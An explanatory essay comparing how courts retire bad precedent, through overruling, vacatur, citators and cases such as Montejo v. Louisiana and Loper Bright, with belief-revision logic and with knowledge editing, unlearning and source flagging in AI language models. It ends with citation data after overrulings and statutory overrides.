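# How legal systems retire bad precedent as a model for correcting knowledge in AI systems

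## Background: retired precedents and where AI models store knowledge

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, courts decide new cases partly by following old ones. Some of the old decisions turn out to be wrong, and others go out of date. Courts and legislatures can strip such a decision of its authority, but the opinion usually stays in the law reports and databases, and lawyers rely on indexes to find out that it has lost its authority. Developers of AI language models have a comparable problem. Their models learn from huge collections of text that mix current, outdated and false statements, and a correction published later does not by itself remove what a model learned earlier.

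### Precedent and the court hierarchy

A precedent is a past court decision that later courts must or may follow. Lawyers call the doctrine of following precedent stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided. A 2018 Congressional Research Service report traces its American form to the English common law of the eighteenth century, when the jurist William Blackstone wrote that judges should follow earlier decisions unless these were "flatly absurd or unjust". A decision is "good law" if it is still valid on the point a lawyer cites it for. One opinion often settles several points, and it may later stop being good law on only one of them.

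A court must follow the decisions of courts above it in the same jurisdiction. The federal courts have three main levels: trial courts, courts of appeals (most of which cover a region called a circuit) and the Supreme Court. Each state has its own hierarchy. A federal appeals court must therefore apply a Supreme Court decision even if it thinks the decision is plainly mistaken. Decisions of other courts at the same level can be persuasive but are not binding. According to a guide from Pepperdine University, one circuit's opinion does not bind the other circuits, so they can reach contrary answers until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict.

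A court has more freedom when it reviews its own past decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court treats stare decisis as a "principle of policy" and will depart from an earlier constitutional ruling if it finds a special justification or at least strong grounds, weighing the error against such things as people's reliance on the old rule. Often the Court avoids deciding whether to overrule a case by distinguishing it (finding that the facts or the law differ in some way that matters) or limiting it to a narrower set of situations, so the old decision still stands in a reduced form. The Court rarely overrules a decision outright, but it had overturned 322 of its own decisions by 2018, according to Empirical SCOTUS's *The Strength of Precedent is in the Justices’ Actions, Not Words*. Those decisions had stood for a median of 18 years, and the oldest for 137.

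### An example: *Michigan v. Jackson*

In *Michigan v. Jackson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that if a defendant asked for a lawyer at an arraignment or similar hearing and the police then started an interrogation, any waiver of the right to a lawyer for that interrogation was invalid. American courts had to apply that rule for 23 years.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Jackson* in *Montejo v. Louisiana* (2009). Jesse Montejo was charged with murder, and at a preliminary hearing in 2002 he stood silent while the judge ordered a lawyer for him. Later that day two detectives read him his rights and took him to look for the murder weapon. On the trip he wrote a letter of apology to the victim's widow, and he met his lawyer only afterwards. The jury heard about the letter and convicted him, and he was sentenced to death. Louisiana's highest court held that *Jackson* did not protect him because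 he had never asked for a lawyer.

Five of the nine justices rejected both proposed readings of *Jackson*. They thought that requiring defendants to request a lawyer was unworkable in the many states that appoint one without a request. Dropping the requirement, as Montejo wanted, would have separated the rule from its purpose, which was to stop police from badgering people who had already asked for counsel. So the majority announced that *Jackson* "should be and now is overruled".

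The Court also set aside the Louisiana judgment, even though it thought Louisiana had been right to reject the *Jackson* claim. Montejo had understandably not objected under a related but narrower rule, from *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981), because *Jackson* offered him more protection. Now that *Jackson* was overruled, the Court thought he should have a chance to raise that objection.

*Jackson* still begins on page 625 of volume 475 of the *United States Reports*, the Court's official series, with the wording it had in 1986. Nothing on that page mentions that *Montejo* overruled it in 2009. The series also still contains the decisions that rest on *Jackson*, its dependents. For instance, *Michigan v. Harvey* (1990) allowed prosecutors to use statements taken in breach of *Jackson* to challenge a defendant's testimony at trial. The *Montejo* majority quoted *Harvey* several times and did not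 overrule it, but the rule to which *Harvey* made an exception no longer exists.

### How a decision loses force

Overruling is one of five main ways a decision can become what we call retired authority. The term also covers repealed statutes and rules.

| What happens | Who acts | From when | What stays in the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | A higher court, on appeal in the same case | The higher court's judgment | The opinion; citators and careful citations note the reversal |
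| Vacated | A higher court or the issuing court, in the same case | The order | Usually the opinion, without binding force; sometimes only a notice |
| Withdrawn | The issuing court itself | The order | A notice, a replacement opinion, or stray copies of the original |
| Overruled | A later court with the power to do so, normally in a different case | The later decision, for cases still open | The whole opinion, unaltered |
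| Overridden | The legislature, by passing or amending a statute | The date that the statute or its transition rules set | The whole opinion, unaltered |

The first two rows depend on the distinction between a judgment, which decides who wins, and an opinion, which explains why. An appeal challenges the judgment, but later courts follow the opinion. If a higher court reverses on one ground, the lower court's reasoning on another point may therefore keep its authority. Vacating a decision is supposed to be more thorough. The law firm Dickinson Wright's note *Decisions That Have Been Reversed or Vacated “On Other Grounds”* quotes a federal appeals court as saying that a vacated decision "has no precedential authority whatsoever".

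A court may vacate a decision without thinking it wrong. The most common reason is that the dispute ended before the higher court could review it. In *Morath v. Lewis*, a 2020 Supreme Court of Texas case, parents had sued over the state's standardized school exams, and the court of appeals had ruled that their suit could go ahead. The parents dropped their claims after the state's education commissioner had filed his brief in the Supreme Court. The state could then no longer challenge the adverse opinion, so the Supreme Court vacated both the judgment and the opinion, without saying whether the opinion was correct. (Texas courts, unlike federal courts, can vacate a judgment and leave the opinion standing.) The court explained that vacating the opinion removed its binding force but did not strike it from the reporters, and that later courts could still rely on it if they found it persuasive.

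Practice elsewhere is less consistent than the formula suggests. *This Is Unprecedented* (Moberly, 2012) collects statements from courts in Arizona and ten other states that vacated opinions have no value as precedent, but it also lists a number of exceptions. In 1995, one federal appeals court adopted the analysis of a vacated opinion as its own. In 2010, a federal trial court in California wrote that a vacated judgment keeps its authority on any issue that the vacating order did not address, which is hard to reconcile with "no precedential authority whatsoever". In Moberly's view, lawyers should be free to cite vacated opinions for their persuasive value, as long as they tell the court about the vacatur.

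Whether a vacated opinion stays in print can depend on the printing schedule. Circuit Judge Thomas (2007), dissenting in part in *ALDF v Veneman* from an order that vacated an opinion at the parties' request, described the practice of West, the main American publisher of case reports. If the order arrives before West prints the bound volume, West removes the opinion and puts a notice at its page. If the order arrives later, the opinion stays in the volume. In either case, electronic copies may continue to circulate. Thomas wrote that survival is "a matter of chance, not the product of deliberate choice". Partly for this reason, Thomas's court had already changed its practice. It used to vacate a panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but now it leaves the opinion in place and declares that nobody may cite it as precedent. This replaced something near deletion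 with a flag, which is a warning attached to a source that remains in place.

Thomas was writing for six judges who had lost the vote, so the dissent can't be used to predict how that court would rule in a given case. But the worry that parties will bargain precedents away is widespread. Thomas quoted another judge, Frank Easterbrook: "There is no common law writ of erasure." In Texas, settling parties in four unrelated cases asked the state's supreme court to vacate the lower courts' opinions, and the court refused all four requests. In a 2025 concurrence in *Megatel C90-2, Inc. v. Bank of Utah*, Justice Sullivan could find at most two cases in which the court had carefully weighed such a request under its present rule and granted it.

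Withdrawal is the simplest of the five. In a short order, *In re Dean E. Smith* (2020), the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals withdrew an opinion it had issued eight weeks earlier, while the case stayed open. A court that withdraws an opinion may replace it with a better one or may never return to the question.

Rhodes (2022) explains in *Loving Retroactivity* that the U.S. Supreme Court's constitutional decisions govern all pending and future cases on direct review, even if the events took place under the old rule. Direct review means the ordinary appeals from the original judgment. The Court applied the same principle to a tax dispute in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). Montejo lost the protection of *Jackson* in this way, even though it was still good law when detectives approached him in 2002.

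Cases that have run out of appeals mostly stay closed. The law firm Duane Morris, summarizing a 2021 Supreme Court decision, explains that a new rule about criminal procedure ordinarily does not reopen a final conviction, while a new rule about what conduct the law can punish does.

Congress can displace a court's interpretation of a statute by amending the statute, without any court taking part. Displacing a constitutional ruling this way is much harder because it takes a constitutional amendment, and the Congressional Research Service counted only five Supreme Court precedents overturned by one. In either case the text of the old opinion stays the same and later opinions need not mention the change, so somebody has to notice that the new text and the old case concern the same question. Amended court rules create the same problem. The National Law Review reported on defense counsel who cited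 cases on what information a party may demand before trial, even though an amendment to the federal rules had "dramatically changed" the standard. Counsel argued that the new version might not apply. The court answered that it covered all proceedings pending on its effective date where that was just and practicable, and it treated the outdated citations as a misrepresentation that deserved sanctions.

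### Citators

Because a case's text gives no warning that later courts have rejected it, lawyers use a citator, an index that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how each one treated it. Emory University's *Case Law and Citators* names the main American ones as Shepard's (part of the Lexis database), KeyCite (introduced in 1997), and Bloomberg Law's BCite, and notes that free services often lack one. According to University of San Diego's *Citators for Cases*, a citator shows both what happened to the case on appeal and whether another court, in a different case, has found it wrong on a point of law. Rulings of the second kind are called negative treatment, which ranges from overruling the case, through criticizing it, to merely refusing to follow it.

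The services condense all this into colored flags and symbols. Dixon-Caldwell (2025), in *Understanding KeyCite and Shepard’s Symbols on Westlaw and Lexis*, tells researchers that a case without a flag is still good law. Many lawyers read the screen this way, but doing so is safe only if the citator has caught everything, and audits have found that citators miss things. A second guide from the University of San Diego is more cautious, saying that flags help identify potential weaknesses but do not replace analysis. For example, a red flag on an opinion that settled four points does not show which of them is no longer good law.

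Lawyers have a professional duty to check that the cases they cite are still good law. American ethics rules require competent representation, and Bast and Harrell (2004), in *Ethical Obligations*, count using a citator among the fundamental tasks of legal research. They mention a 1994 case in which the court noted that the plaintiffs had relied on one overruled decision and one reversed one. Lawyers also may not hide such a problem once they find it. Lebovits, in *Legal Writing Ethics*, extends this rule to cases that a higher court reversed on grounds unrelated to the point at issue. The duty to check has recently begun to extend to the other side's filings. *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, from the UIC Law Library, recounts that some courts confronted with AI-invented cases have asked opposing lawyers why they did not notice. Invented cases are false authority and never deserved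 reliance, whereas *Jackson* was sound to cite until May 26, 2009.

### Where a language model's claims come from

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A claim in its answer can come from three places.

The first is the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A large model has billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next piece of text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. Over an enormous quantity of text, each passage changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and each weight is shaped by a great many passages. The weights contain no list of the training texts. The model can reproduce some passages nearly word for word, and researchers can roughly estimate which training documents contributed to a given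 answer. The developer may well have kept the training texts, but they don't show what the model learned from each one.

Suppose a model's training text included a large library of American case law. It would contain opinions from 1986 to 2009 that apply *Jackson* as settled law, as well as *Montejo* and later opinions. Nothing in a 1995 opinion shows that its central rule will be overruled in 2009, and training would push the weights toward its statement of the rule as readily as toward the later correction. The version the model gives may then depend on how often each appeared in the training text, or on how the user phrases the question.

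The second place is the collection of documents that a retrieval system searches. The system usually looks for passages that resemble the question and gives the best matches to the model before it answers. Each document still has a title and a date, and an operator can remove it, replace it or attach a warning to it. But a search that ranks only by resemblance doesn't account for validity, so it could rank *Jackson* highly for a question about police questioning after an arraignment, even though the case has been overruled.

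The third is the text of the conversation: the user's question, anything the user pastes in, the developer's instructions and the model's own earlier answers. Retrieved documents also go into the model's context, the text it can read at one time, but they differ from the conversation in who chose the material and whether anyone could have checked it first. A user who writes that *Jackson* is no longer good law may well get a better answer, but the weights don't change, so the next user starts from the same point. A model also has no built-in counterpart to the court hierarchy, so no fixed rule decides which controls when the weights and a retrieved document support different answers.

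Developers have different tools for these places. *Knowledge editing* replaces one specific claim in a model with another, often by computing a small adjustment to selected weights. An edit about *Jackson* should also change the answers to related questions, such as which parts of *Harvey* are still good law. Researchers call these further changes the ripple effect.

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model to remove the influence of particular training data. Researchers usually compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without that data. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so most unlearning methods try to approximate it. Complete unlearning would be unhelpful for a retired precedent, because a lawyer needs a model that can state both what *Jackson* held and that it is no longer good law.

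In *source flagging*, the system attaches a warning to a document, for instance that a later court has overruled it, and gives the model the warning together with the text. The model's weights don't change. This is the closest method to a citator, and like a citator, it works only if somebody has noticed the problem. It also covers only documents that the system fetches.

When the Supreme Court overruled *Jackson*, it could identify the decision by volume and page, and every citator could flag it. Overruled decisions stay in the published record, marked as bad law. An AI model may have learned from the same decision, and from hundreds of opinions that repeated it, without keeping any record of those sources. There may be no page to mark, so it is unclear how much of the legal method would still work for a model.

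## The logic of withdrawing a rule and its consequences

*Montejo* overruled *Jackson* in a single sentence and left lawyers to work out what remained of *Harvey* and the other decisions that rest on *Jackson*. The same problem arises whenever someone removes a claim from a connected set, because they must decide what happens to the claims that imply it and the claims that depend on it. Logicians began studying this problem in the 1970s with legal codes as their example, and their answer developed into the standard theory of rational belief change.

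### Repealing a rule that other rules imply

Suppose a town has four traffic rules:

- An e-scooter counts as a motor vehicle.
- Anyone who drives a motor vehicle must carry insurance.
- Anyone who drives a motor vehicle must hold a license.
- Children on bicycles must wear helmets.

Together, the classification of e-scooters and the insurance rule oblige e-scooter riders to carry insurance, though neither rule does so alone. The council now votes to withdraw that obligation, but no single sentence states it, so there is none to delete. Dropping the classification would also end the license requirement for e-scooter riders, and dropping the insurance rule would let car drivers go uninsured. Dropping both would also work, but it would remove more than necessary.

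Logicians call the removal of a norm from a code derogation. Tamargo et al. (2021) define it as eliminating the norm together with whatever part of the code implies it, and in the town's case two different deletions fit that definition. The Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón put the puzzle to the logician David Makinson. Carnota and Rodríguez, in *Carlos Alchourrón y la inteligencia artificial*, report that Makinson at first saw no role for logic because it could not determine which of several possible outcomes to choose. He later settled on the more modest aim of using logic to generate all the candidates and state conditions that every acceptable one must meet.

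Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, called the candidates remainders. A remainder is a part of the code that does not imply the unwanted consequence but would if any one of the deleted rules were put back. In the town's code, one remainder contains the classification, license and helmet rules, and the other contains the insurance, license and helmet rules. To get a single outcome, they ranked the rules and used that ranking to rank the remainders. The ranking of the rules could be partial, leaving some pairs unranked.

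Legal systems already contain such rankings. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) describes three: a rule from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. If state law classifies e-scooters as motor vehicles and the town wrote the insurance rule, the classification stays because it comes from the higher source. But the rankings can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a new statute lets private road operators exploit the roadside commercially, while an older one lets electricity companies use it for their lines. The operators' rule is later, but the companies' rule is arguably more specific, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the companies must now pay.

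New rules can create the same uncertainty without any repeal. Maranhão and colleagues imagine a code under which Brasília is the capital of Brazil and the federal administration must sit in the capital. The legislature then orders the administration to sit in Rio de Janeiro. This order is consistent with each old rule alone but contradicts the two together. Lawyers could keep the statement about the capital, keep the rule about the administration, or give up both. Each choice has side effects. For instance, if Brasília remains the capital, it might still receive money under a budget rule for housing offices that have moved away.

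Most real councils would probably write an exception for e-scooters into the insurance rule. Maranhão and colleagues call this refinement, which means replacing a rule with a weaker version of itself. The U.S. Supreme Court did something similar in *Riley v. California* (2014), where it let police keep searching people they arrest but generally required a warrant to search the data on a phone.

### The AGM theory

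The puzzle turned out not to depend on law. In 1985 Alchourrón, Makinson and the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors published a general theory, which logicians call AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that is closed under logical consequence, meaning that K contains everything that follows from its sentences. No real person believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's suggestion that K instead holds what a person is committed to believing.

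The theory has three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and all that follows from it. Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p without putting anything in its place. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it. AGM sets six basic conditions, or postulates, for contraction:

| Postulate | Formally | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p), where Cn adds all logical consequences | The result is again a closed set |
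| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p is not in K ÷ p | The sentence really goes |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | Contraction adds nothing new |
| Vacuity | If p is not in K, then K ÷ p = K | Removing an absent sentence changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Wording makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Putting p back restores everything lost |

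The main theorem of 1985 states that an operation satisfies all six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction, a procedure that selects the best remainders and keeps only what they have in common. Simpler procedures fail. Carnota and Rodríguez explain that if one keeps only what all the remainders share, a later revision removes everything except the new belief and its consequences. If one always picks a single remainder, revision can produce an opinion on every question.

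Levi's formula defines revision as a contraction that removes the denial of p, followed by an expansion that adds p: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The postulates for revision require that the result contain p, that it be consistent if p is, and that p simply be added to K if nothing in K contradicts it. They also forbid adding anything that K + p would not contain. As with contraction, the result must be closed and must not depend on wording. The requirement that the result always contain p is the most controversial, because it leaves no way to reject an incredible claim.

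None of this determines which remainder is best. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, roughly how useful each one is in inquiry, so that a law of nature is kept over a single observation. But the ranking has to compare every pair of beliefs, and few real bodies of knowledge have a ranking that complete. The theory describes a tidy repeal, but the council still has to decide whether it cares more about licensed e-scooters or insured cars.

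### The dispute over recovery

The recovery postulate is meant to stop people from discarding more than they need to, but it has an odd effect in the town's code. A closed set that contains the classification also contains the weaker claim "if e-scooter riders need insurance, then e-scooters are motor vehicles". Dropping that claim never helps remove the insurance requirement, so an AGM contraction keeps it. Suppose the council removes the insurance requirement by giving up the classification, and the license requirement for e-scooters goes with it. A year later, the council orders e-scooter riders to carry insurance. Together with the leftover conditional, this order implies the classification and therefore the license requirement, although the council did not vote to restore either.

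The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had any child. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Under Recovery, the reader would also go back to believing that she had a son and a daughter, even though the only source for that is the novel.

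One solution is to use a belief base, which lists only the claims that someone holds in their own right. Derived claims are not listed, and they disappear when they lose their support. The leftover conditional was never an entry in the town's code, so a later insurance requirement would bring back nothing else. However, Maranhão and colleagues point out that contracting a base can remove too much. If a council deletes the whole insurance rule, it also loses the rule's application to cars, which a closed set could have kept as a separate belief.

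Belief bases also show why it matters which rules a legislature writes down. If the town adds a fifth rule to its code requiring e-scooter riders to hold a license, nobody's duties change, because the other rules already imply it. But if the council later drops the classification, the license requirement will remain because it is now a rule of its own. Maranhão and colleagues describe a 2009 Brazilian statute that explicitly stated an age of consent that had previously followed from other provisions. They argue that the same amendment can have different effects on codes with the same consequences, so a list of current obligations isn't enough to predict what a repeal will do.

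### Truth maintenance systems

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stored each belief with the reasons for holding it. Each reason listed the beliefs that must currently be in force and the beliefs that must not be. The program labeled a belief "in" if at least one of its reasons was satisfied, and "out" otherwise.

In the town's code, "e-scooter riders need a license" has one reason, which consists of the classification and the license rule. If the council drops the classification, the program follows its records to that belief, finds no other reason for it, and labels it "out." If the fifth rule were in place, the belief would have a second reason and stay "in." The other list handles defaults. For example, a legal database could treat a precedent as good law as long as "a later court has overruled it" is "out." Entering an overruling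 would then change the precedent's label and trigger a check of every belief that depends on it.

Doyle's program could also trace a contradiction back through the recorded reasons to the assumptions behind it and withdraw one of them. It did not let two beliefs support each other when nothing else supported them. It kept withdrawn beliefs in memory with their reasons, much as law reports keep overruled opinions, so that it could restore them without deriving them again. But this works only if the reasons have been recorded, and choosing which assumption to withdraw is no easier than the council's choice between the classification and the insurance rule.

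### *Loper Bright* and the decisions that survived *Chevron*

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required federal courts to accept a government agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if the interpretation was reasonable. Courts used this method to uphold agency rules for four decades. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishers challenged a rule that could make them pay for government-required observers on their boats. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review agency actions, requires judges to decide for themselves what a law means.

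Once *Chevron* was overruled, a truth maintenance system would recheck every holding that courts had reached by deferring to an agency and withdraw any that had no other support. The Supreme Court ruled this out, saying that it was not calling into question the earlier cases that relied on *Chevron*. Stare decisis still protects their holdings that particular agency actions were lawful, including the clean-air holding in *Chevron* itself. A court needs a special justification to overrule one of these holdings, and its reliance on *Chevron* is not enough.

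In the logicians' terms, the Court turned derived claims into entries in the base. Each holding used to rest on the method and now rests on the fact that a court decided the question. Agencies can't use the method to defend new rules. Justice Kagan, in dissent, doubted that the old holdings were safe, because a judge who wanted to discard one could always find something to call a special justification. Even so, *Loper Bright* is good evidence that legal systems don't automatically withdraw whatever rests on a retired authority. *Montejo* contained no comparable instruction about decisions that rested on *Jackson*, so courts have to settle those one at a time.

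### Why courts keep decisions they think are wrong

In AGM, the downside of a change is the loss of beliefs, but courts also consider the harm to people. The Congressional Research Service lists five factors that the Supreme Court has weighed when deciding whether to overrule a constitutional precedent: the quality of its reasoning, whether lower courts can apply its rule in practice (workability), whether it fits with related decisions, whether the understanding of the facts has changed, and how far people and institutions have relied on it. Only reliance is always a reason to keep a precedent that the Court now thinks is wrong. For example, a company may have signed contracts under the old rule, or a legislature may have built a program around it.

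Courts also keep precedents they doubt for the sake of stability. Following precedent makes outcomes predictable, saves courts from deciding the same questions again, and supports the view that the law is more than the preferences of the current justices. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the controlling opinion kept the central holding of *Roe v. Wade* on abortion, although several justices who voted to keep it seem to have seriously doubted its reasoning. The Court overruled both cases thirty years later. Justice Scalia accepted a long line of decisions that apply the Bill of Rights to the states, despite misgivings about their basis, because they were old and narrow.

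The Court protects its readings of statutes more strongly than its readings of the Constitution, since Congress can fix a mistaken reading of a statute by amending it. *Loper Bright* therefore gave the old holdings stronger protection by placing them under statutory stare decisis. The Congressional Research Service also reports the criticism that the Court applies the stare decisis factors unpredictably and uses precedent to shield its own errors. The Court has never given a complete list of the factors or said how much each one weighs. In AGM terms, judges choose among remainders, but nobody outside the Court can write down the rule they use.

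### Only the Supreme Court may overrule the Supreme Court

Sometimes a later decision undermines a precedent without mentioning it. If the precedent directly controls a case, lower courts must still follow it and leave the overruling to the Supreme Court. *Wilko v. Swan* (1953) allowed investors to sue their brokers under the Securities Act even if they had agreed to arbitrate. By the late 1980s the Court had rejected most of *Wilko*'s reasoning in other cases, and a federal appeals court treated it as obsolete. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), the Supreme Court agreed that *Wilko* was wrong and overruled it, but criticized the appeals court for disregarding it before the Supreme Court had overruled it.

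*Agostini v. Felton* (1997) confirmed the rule. New York City wanted to lift a court order that stopped it from sending public school teachers into religious schools. The order rested on a 1985 precedent that later cases had undercut. The trial court refused. The Supreme Court overruled the precedent but said the trial court had been right to refuse, because the precedent was still binding at the time.

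So American law can contain a contradiction for years, whereas an AGM belief set cannot, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, which makes all inconsistent closed sets identical. A belief base can hold conflicting entries and keep them distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a form of revision for bases, called external revision, that first adds the new claim and then removes what conflicts with it. The years between the cases that undermined *Wilko* and the case that overruled it resemble the gap between those two steps. In Makinson's screened revision, a set of core beliefs is immune to revision, and the procedure rejects any new claim that contradicts it. The precedents of higher courts serve as this core for a trial court.

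de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, applies a similar principle to legal search systems. A norm changes status only through an act that the legal system recognizes, such as a repeal or a binding decision. How often a rule appears in a collection of texts is evidence about the law, but it doesn't make the rule valid. If a later decision may have overruled an earlier one without naming it, de Martim wants the system to rely on an authoritative ruling that says so, or else to flag the question for a lawyer, and never to infer the change silently.

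### Editing a language model as belief revision

Researchers have often described knowledge editing as a form of belief revision. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that treating editing this way raises all the old difficulties of belief revision and adds new ones. They list twelve open problems, several of which have clear legal parallels.

Editing a model raises the same problem the council faced. If a developer tells a model that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, this could mean that both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. No agreed method determines which answer is right, so nobody can say how the edited model should behave. Edits also lack context. A typical test edit consists of the words "The Space Needle is in" and the new ending "London", with no source or explanation. A court that overrules a precedent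 gives reasons, and readers know what authority the court has. An edit without a source gives a model no basis for distinguishing a developer's correction from a user's false claim.

It is also unclear whether models have beliefs to revise. A model learns from many authors who disagree, and it may imitate different authors in different contexts, so an edit might change its answers when it imitates one author but not another. Training to predict text also gives a model little practice in revising its views, since the training text doesn't change. An edit is often just a few more steps of the same kind of training, so it may not amount to rational revision. Hase and colleagues also mention some contrary evidence. Further training to give truthful, consistent answers may push a model toward a single set of beliefs, and one experiment found that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources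 than from noisy ones.

They also built a test in which the right answer is known. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on statements about an artificial world. In that world some facts make others likely: where someone studied affects their probable occupation. For comparison, they computed what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same statements using the rules of probability. For each possible occupation, this reasoner calculates

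P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation, given school) × P(school),

where the sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended. If an edit moves someone to a new school, the probabilities of the schools shift and the probable occupation may shift too.

On the sentences the edits targeted, the model gave the new school every time. When the new school should also have changed the occupation, the model gave the right occupation only 1% of the time. Its probabilities for these facts were off by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 before the edit. Facts about other people hardly changed. The model could even assign a high probability to a new statement but not to a sentence stating that it is true.

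The 1% comes from a test of one editing method on one small model, which handled "and", "or" and "not" badly even before it was edited. It is not an estimate for today's large models, and Hase and colleagues allow that a larger model might do better. Later experiments measure such ripple effects in larger models. The conceptual problems don't depend on model size. Hase and colleagues also note that almost all tests of editing replace a true answer with a false one, although earlier work found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. Success on such tests is therefore weak evidence that editing can correct a model's mistakes.

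Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad argued in 2023 that developers should not treat models as editable stores of knowledge and should consider instead updating the documents that a retrieval system searches. Hase and colleagues, who cite this argument, reply that developers will still need control over individual beliefs in a model, and that the editing task should be defined better.

### Matching the legal operations to the AI ones

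The logic makes it possible to compare the two fields operation by operation.

| In law | In logic | In an AI system | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling | Revision | Knowledge editing | An overruling comes with reasons and a known source |
| Vacating or withdrawing without replacement | Contraction | Unlearning, or deleting a document | The opinion often stays in print; unlearning aims to remove its influence |
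| Limiting a precedent | Refinement | An edit that applies only in some contexts | A court can state the exception in words |
| Saving earlier holdings, as in *Loper Bright* | Making derived claims basic | Checking that chosen answers survive an edit | A developer must list the answers in advance |
| A citator's warning | Labeling a belief "out" but keeping it | Source flagging | A flag does not change the weights |
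| The rule against inferred overruling | Screened revision | Refusing unauthorized corrections | Most factual claims have no authorized corrector |

Knowledge editing superficially resembles overruling, but it lacks most of what makes an overruling usable. For example, lawyers can read *Loper Bright* to find out which earlier holdings survive, but a change to a model's weights doesn't come with a statement of which of the model's other knowledge still holds.

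The biggest obstacle to applying the legal method to an AI model is that its weights don't record which claims it learned from which others. A truth maintenance system can find the beliefs that depend on a withdrawn one because someone recorded those dependencies. A model may also have learned a dependent claim directly from text instead of deriving it from the withdrawn claim. Developers could keep the reasons outside the model, in the documents that a retrieval system searches, and have ordinary software follow the links, but that would cover only answers that come from those documents.

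The legal list is far from perfect, because a citator records that one case cites another but not whether the later result would stand without the earlier one. Courts work out the rest as disputes arise, and developers could similarly ask an edited model a range of related questions and repair the wrong answers. But I think the similarity is only partial, because a lawyer with a list of citing cases has a limited number of places to look, while a developer has to guess which questions to ask.

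Another objection is that courts have an authority over the law that developers don't have over facts. When the Supreme Court overrules a precedent, the precedent stops being the law because the Court has said so. A developer who edits a model doesn't make the old claim false, and may be wrong about it. This matters less for claims that depend on dated official acts, such as whether a case is good law, whether a drug has approval or who holds an office, because a system can record the act and change the claim's status accordingly. Developers can't settle claims about history or medicine this way, but they can record who judged a claim false and on what evidence, which at least lets others reverse the correction.

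The rule in *Agostini* transfers worst to AI systems. A trial judge who applies a precedent that is likely to be overruled is doing the job properly, because the parties can appeal and courts across the country need to apply the same law. But a model that repeats a factual claim against strong evidence, merely because nobody in authority has withdrawn it, misinforms its users. Law offers a partial remedy, which is to state separately whether a precedent binds a court and whether its reasoning still holds up. A lawyer who asked about *Wilko* in 1988 needed to know both that it bound every lower federal court and that the Supreme Court had rejected most of its reasoning.

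## How long courts go on citing retired precedents

Lower courts must stop following a Supreme Court precedent once the Court overrules it or Congress overrides it by amending the statute the Court had interpreted. Citation records show that courts quickly cite a precedent less after an overruling, but that their citations change very little after an override.

### How the main study measured reliance

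The best evidence comes from *After the Override* (Broughman and Widiss, 2017). The study compared Supreme Court decisions that the Court later overruled, decisions that Congress overrode, and a control group that neither had rejected. The control decisions resembled the others in subject, year and other respects. All the overrulings and overrides took place between 1985 and 2011. The study used the citator Shepard's to count the later opinions citing each decision, generally from five years before the overruling or override to ten years after it.

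A simple count would be misleading, because an opinion may cite a case only to say that it is no longer good law. Widiss (2020), in *Communication Breakdown*, explains that the study therefore used net citations, based on the labels that Shepard's gives each citation:

net citations = (positive + neutral + "cited by") − (warning + caution + questioned)

Suppose 26 opinions cite a decision in one year and three of them carry a warning. Subtracting those three from the other 23 leaves 20 net citations. Turning a neutral citation into a warning lowers the total by two, so net citations can fall even if just as many opinions cite the case.

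Broughman and Widiss then divided each later year's net citations by the decision's yearly average before the event. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 0.5 means net citations have halved.

Some decline is normal. Ryan Black and James Spriggs documented in 2013 that courts cite Supreme Court decisions less and less as they age, even if nobody has rejected them. To separate the effect of an overruling from ordinary aging, Broughman and Widiss used a differences-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group of interest:

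effect = (retired after − retired before) − (control after − control before)

This works only if the retired decisions would otherwise have aged like the controls.

Unlike an overruling, a new statute usually applies only to what happens after it takes effect. For a few years, then, courts are right to apply an overridden precedent to older disputes. For this reason, Broughman and Widiss left out the year of the event and the two years after it, and the general result held when they left out more years or fewer.

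### What happened to the citations

After an overruling, net citations dropped rapidly compared with the years before it. After an override, they fell only gradually, in almost the same pattern as citations to the control decisions, which nobody had rejected. Ten years after an override, courts still widely cited most of the overridden decisions as controlling.

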